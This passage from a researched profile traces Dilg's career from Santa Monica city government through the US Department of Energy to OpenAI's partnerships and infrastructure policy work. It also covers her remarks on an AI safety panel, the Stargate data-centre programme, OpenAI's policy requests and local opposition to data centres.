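In their farewell tribute, Himmelrich and McCowan wrote that the city could not have got through 2020 without her. They reported that it had kept its AAA rating, expected no deficit over the next five years, and had losses within $2 million of the $224 million staff had forecast. The forecast ran to June 2022, so the final year's losses had to be estimated. Himmelrich had also sat on the council that appointed Dilg and approved the cuts, so she was praising decisions she had taken part in.

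Dilg and McCowan called the restructuring painful but did not say how many people had lost their jobs. They welcomed the new police oversight commission without mentioning the unrest that led to it. Seven weeks earlier, Casuso (2021) had reported the OIR Group's main finding that a "woefully unprepared" police department improvised its response to violence it should have seen coming. Local reporters covered the cuts and the unrest closely but offered little independent judgement of Dilg. The Santa Monica Daily Press report on her resignation consisted largely of the city's statement.

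## From the Department of Energy to OpenAI

Dilg's next known job after Santa Monica was senior adviser at the US Department of Energy, in the Office of the Under Secretary for Infrastructure. The department created this office in 2022 to carry out three recent energy and infrastructure laws, according to its *Meet the Office of the Under Secretary for Infrastructure*. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 provided more than $62 billion for the department's programmes, and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added $35.5 billion. Both figures come from the office's 2025 brochure, *Meet DOE's Office of Infrastructure*.

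### Public money and private investment

The department had paid for energy research for decades. The new office handled the later, more expensive stages, when a company builds its first full-size plant and then tries to build more. Private investors often avoid the first plant because nobody yet knows how reliably it will run or what its output will cost.

The office's two main ways to bring in investors were cost sharing and loans. Many of its programmes required the recipient to pay half, so a company that wanted $100 million towards a factory had to find another $100 million. The office's loan division, which the Department of Energy called a "Bridge to Bankability", could lend more than $350 billion. The idea was that commercial banks would be more willing to finance a technology once government loans had helped build the first projects.

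Another division had over $20 billion for factories, cleaner heavy industry and worker training. It also studied supply chains. A country can assemble its own electric cars and still depend on foreign suppliers for the processed minerals in the batteries. The department aimed to have a supply chain by 2030 that could make battery components entirely in the US.

Cost-sharing ensures that private money accompanies public money, but it doesn't show that the grant caused the investment, because some companies would have built their factories anyway. The brochure predicted that federal funds would "unlock" tens of billions of dollars or more from investors, but didn't estimate how much they would have invested without those funds.

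### Dilg's work at the department

Dilg's Issuu profile, the fullest description of her work, lists three tasks. She worked to attract private investment in domestic clean energy supply chains, to get advanced industrial technologies into wide use, and to fit federal funding to local plans for economic growth, particularly in disadvantaged communities and places that depend on the energy industry.

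The last task was the closest to her work in Santa Monica, where she had seen a local budget collapse along with the tax revenue that supported it. But senior advisers usually don't run programmes, and none of her biographies credits her with a particular grant, loan or factory.

IEEE PES adds that she advised the National Economic Council, the White House group that coordinates economic policy. It gives a single description of her work for the Energy Department and the council, saying she guided the use of public resources to draw private investment into energy infrastructure and supply chains, so she may have advised the council as part of her department job. No other biography mentions the council.

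The dates are uncertain too. Dilg left Santa Monica in June 2021 and was at OpenAI by May 2024. The infrastructure office did not exist until 2022, so she spent at most about two and a half years there. She could have joined the department earlier in another role, but what she did in the second half of 2021 is unclear.

### Strategic partnerships at OpenAI

The date Dilg joined OpenAI is unknown. The first firm date for her at the company is 29 May 2024, when she spoke in Geneva as its Head of Strategic Partnerships, according to *AI Governance Day* (2024) by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. She was due at a lunch for leaders of UN bodies the next day, and her biography in ITU's *UN Leaders Roundtable Lunch* (2024) places her in Global Affairs, the OpenAI department that deals with governments and communities.

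The partnerships job concerned how people use AI and had no stated connection with data centres. ASU+GSV Summit, an education and technology conference, described her work as the "safe and responsible deployment" of OpenAI's models in accessibility, agriculture, education, health, humanitarian response, law, policy and scientific discovery. ViVE, a health technology conference, said she worked with public and private organisations. Neither conference's biography of her names a partner or describes a project, so it is hard to tell what she achieved.

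Her undated Issuu profile lists a different role, in which she "leads Global Government Partnerships". This could have been an earlier post, a later one or another description of the same work. The profile's wording suggests that she wrote it before 2025. It describes her Energy Department work as helping the country towards a "net-zero economy", and the ITU biography of May 2024 also mentions clean energy. IEEE PES's later biography omits the word "clean" and refers to "domestic energy infrastructure". That change would suit the Trump administration's priorities, but there may be other reasons for it.

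### Dilg on AI safety

Dilg's only recorded remarks about AI are from the Geneva event, where she sat on two panels. The morning panel, part of a meeting of about 200 senior figures from governments, companies, universities and civil society, discussed how to put principles for governing AI into practice. The afternoon panel was public and covered safety and risk. Its other speakers were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence; and Hakim Hacid of the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

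At the safety panel, Dilg said that OpenAI considered innovation and safety "inextricably intertwined" and never looked at only one of them. She gave the example of attending events like this one, where the company could hear about risks from civil society and respond. According to ITU's summary, she also described what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases its models in stages and uses feedback from each stage to prepare for the next.

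Russell wanted more proof before release. He pointed out that a manufacturer cannot sell an aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, or a medicine without extensive clinical trials. He acknowledged that similar rules would be hard to apply to AI, because even experts cannot see clearly how the models work. But he warned that one disaster could ruin an industry, as he said the Chernobyl accident had done to nuclear power.

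The two positions differ on when a company must have evidence of safety. Under iterative deployment, some of that evidence comes from the public's use of the product, which can reveal problems that no laboratory test would have found. This works well for mistakes that a company can correct later, but it is much less reassuring about a failure on the scale of Chernobyl, the kind Russell had in mind.

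Dilg's best answer was that OpenAI also tests its models. She said the company was "very focused on the technical tools and evaluations" needed to judge capabilities and risks scientifically, and mentioned its work on preparedness, OpenAI's term for planning against severe harms. Chowdhury's remarks showed that those tools still needed much work. She called red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, "an inexact science", and asked how anyone could know when they had done enough of it.

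Dilg also said that OpenAI had built a standard into its image generator and would add it to its video generator before release. ITU does not name the standard in the passage it quotes, but it was probably C2PA, which attaches a record of a file's origin to the file. The record helps people who want to label their images honestly, but it does little to stop others from hiding an image's origin, because a screenshot removes it.

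She then mentioned six security measures OpenAI had published and its new Safety and Security Committee, which she presented as a source of oversight and accountability. The committee, which OpenAI's board had announced the day before, included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so it was not then independent of the management it was meant to oversee.

ITU published only a summary with selected quotations, so Dilg may have answered Russell more directly than it shows. She is not known to have discussed AI in any interview, article or congressional testimony, and there is no public record of her views on data centres or their demand for power. Her longest interview, with Lawdragon in 2021, predates her work in both fields.

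### The move to infrastructure

By May 2025 Dilg was OpenAI's Head of Infrastructure Policy & Partnerships. According to an IEEE PES biography, she led "strategic initiatives" within Stargate, OpenAI's programme of large data centres. OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, so the biography must be from that year or later. Nothing shows that she held the infrastructure title in 2024 or that OpenAI hired her for that role.

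The best guide to the work is OpenAI's *Infrastructure Policy & Partnerships Specialist* (2025), an August advertisement for a job in Global Affairs paying $280,000 a year plus equity. It doesn't mention Dilg, but the job title is so close to hers that the specialist probably worked on her team. The specialist would write policy proposals, work with industry and advocacy groups, and deal with regulators and officials in the US and abroad.

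AI companies need huge amounts of computing power, and governments affect its cost at almost every stage. Export rules limit where companies can send advanced chips, trade agreements affect the price of equipment, and tax incentives can decide which state gets a data centre. OpenAI wanted someone with at least eight years of experience in technology-related government affairs, including work on chips, data centres or supply chains. It also asked for experience negotiating data centre agreements with community groups. In a separate advertisement for an energy policy job, OpenAI asked for experience with energy regulators, utilities and grid operators.

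It is unclear whether Dilg still holds the post in late 2026. Others have represented OpenAI on the subject, including Chris Lehane, its policy chief, and Erin Hodges, who leads infrastructure campaigns in Global Affairs, according to OpenAI's *The Infrastructure Race*. A programme of this size needs more than one spokesperson, so their involvement doesn't mean that Dilg has left.

### Stargate

OpenAI, the cloud computing company Oracle and the investment firm SoftBank plan to spend $500 billion on Stargate, with a goal of 10 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the US by 2029. Data centre capacity is usually measured by power draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

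In April 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found active development at seven sites, three in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. Together they would exceed 9 gigawatts, close to New York City's peak demand. Only the site in Abilene, Texas, was running, at an estimated 0.6 gigawatts. Most of the others had reached only foundations or steel frames. Satellite images of the Ohio site, which is mainly a factory for servers and other equipment, showed cleared land but no large data centre.

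Epoch AI, a research group, judged that there was still time to finish by 2029 but warned that plans could change. OpenAI had already dropped an expansion at Abilene and moved the capacity elsewhere. At least three sites will burn natural gas in their own power plants to avoid the long wait for a grid connection. Epoch AI expected this to save time but raise costs.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced another data centre, a 3.2-gigawatt site near Savannah, Georgia, which is due to receive power in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*.

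### What OpenAI wants from government

OpenAI has set out its requests in letters, policy papers and regulatory filings. The main documents do not name Dilg as an author. Chan Park, then head of US and Canada policy and partnerships, signed a letter to the Energy Department on 7 May 2025, when the department was considering whether to let companies build AI data centres on its land.

Park (2025) asked for faster permits, including deadlines for official reviews and exemptions from full review for projects that repeat an approved design. He also requested low-interest loans, purchase guarantees, cost-sharing and larger tax deductions for research and equipment. Dilg's former office had used loans and cost-sharing for clean energy, so she would have known these tools well. She could plausibly have advised on the letter, but there is no direct evidence that she did.

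In September 2025, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* went further, calling for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. The company also wanted the government to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can give important orders priority, for gas turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment. It promised to work with power companies to use less electricity when demand peaks, and asked regulators to connect data centres sooner if they do this.

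The company's main argument was that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of all US capacity. This is a good reason to build faster, but it doesn't determine who should bear the risk. Taxpayers would cover the loss if a borrower with a loan guarantee failed, and a utility replacing old transformers might have to wait longer if data centres got new ones first.

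OpenAI (2025) also asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power transmission, to make grid connections faster and more predictable for very large electricity users. Keith Heyde, OpenAI's director of industrial compute for energy and manufacturing, signed the filing of 5 December 2025.

The filing also claimed that data centres already lower electricity prices in many areas. It cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis which found that growth in a state's electricity demand had tended to reduce average retail prices through 2024. This makes sense because more customers can share the fixed cost of existing power lines. But the finding concerns total statewide demand, and it may not hold where a single data centre requires new power plants and lines.

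### Electricity bills and local opposition

On 20 January 2026, in *Stargate Community*, OpenAI committed to "paying our own way on energy" so that its operations would not raise electricity prices for the communities around its sites. The method would vary by site. In Wisconsin, its partners would pay for all the necessary power infrastructure through a special electricity rate. In Michigan, the project would finance a new battery storage system but otherwise use the local utility's existing power supply.

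Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details were still unclear. The effect on bills is the hardest part to verify, because utilities raise rates for many reasons and customers cannot easily tell which increase came from a data centre.

In its Georgia plan, OpenAI offered to pay for an independent auditor to check whether it kept its commitments, which included protecting residential electricity prices and cutting its consumption before shortages affected others. It also promised $80 million for local priorities such as schools, health care and housing. Jamie DeLoach, a commissioner in Effingham County, where OpenAI plans to build, said that he and his colleagues had asked tough questions and were satisfied with the answers. The county estimated that revenue from the data centre would cut the average homeowner's property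 taxes by 40 percent.

Other places have been less welcoming. Lordstown, Ohio, which already has a Stargate site, banned future data centres, and residents opposed the project in Saline Township, Michigan, according to Epoch AI. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an order to stop large technology companies from building new data centres in the state for a year. Axios reported that resistance was growing across the political spectrum. Lehane told Axios that companies would win approval only if they were "actually doing right by these communities", and that communities had become much more sophisticated in dealing with developers.
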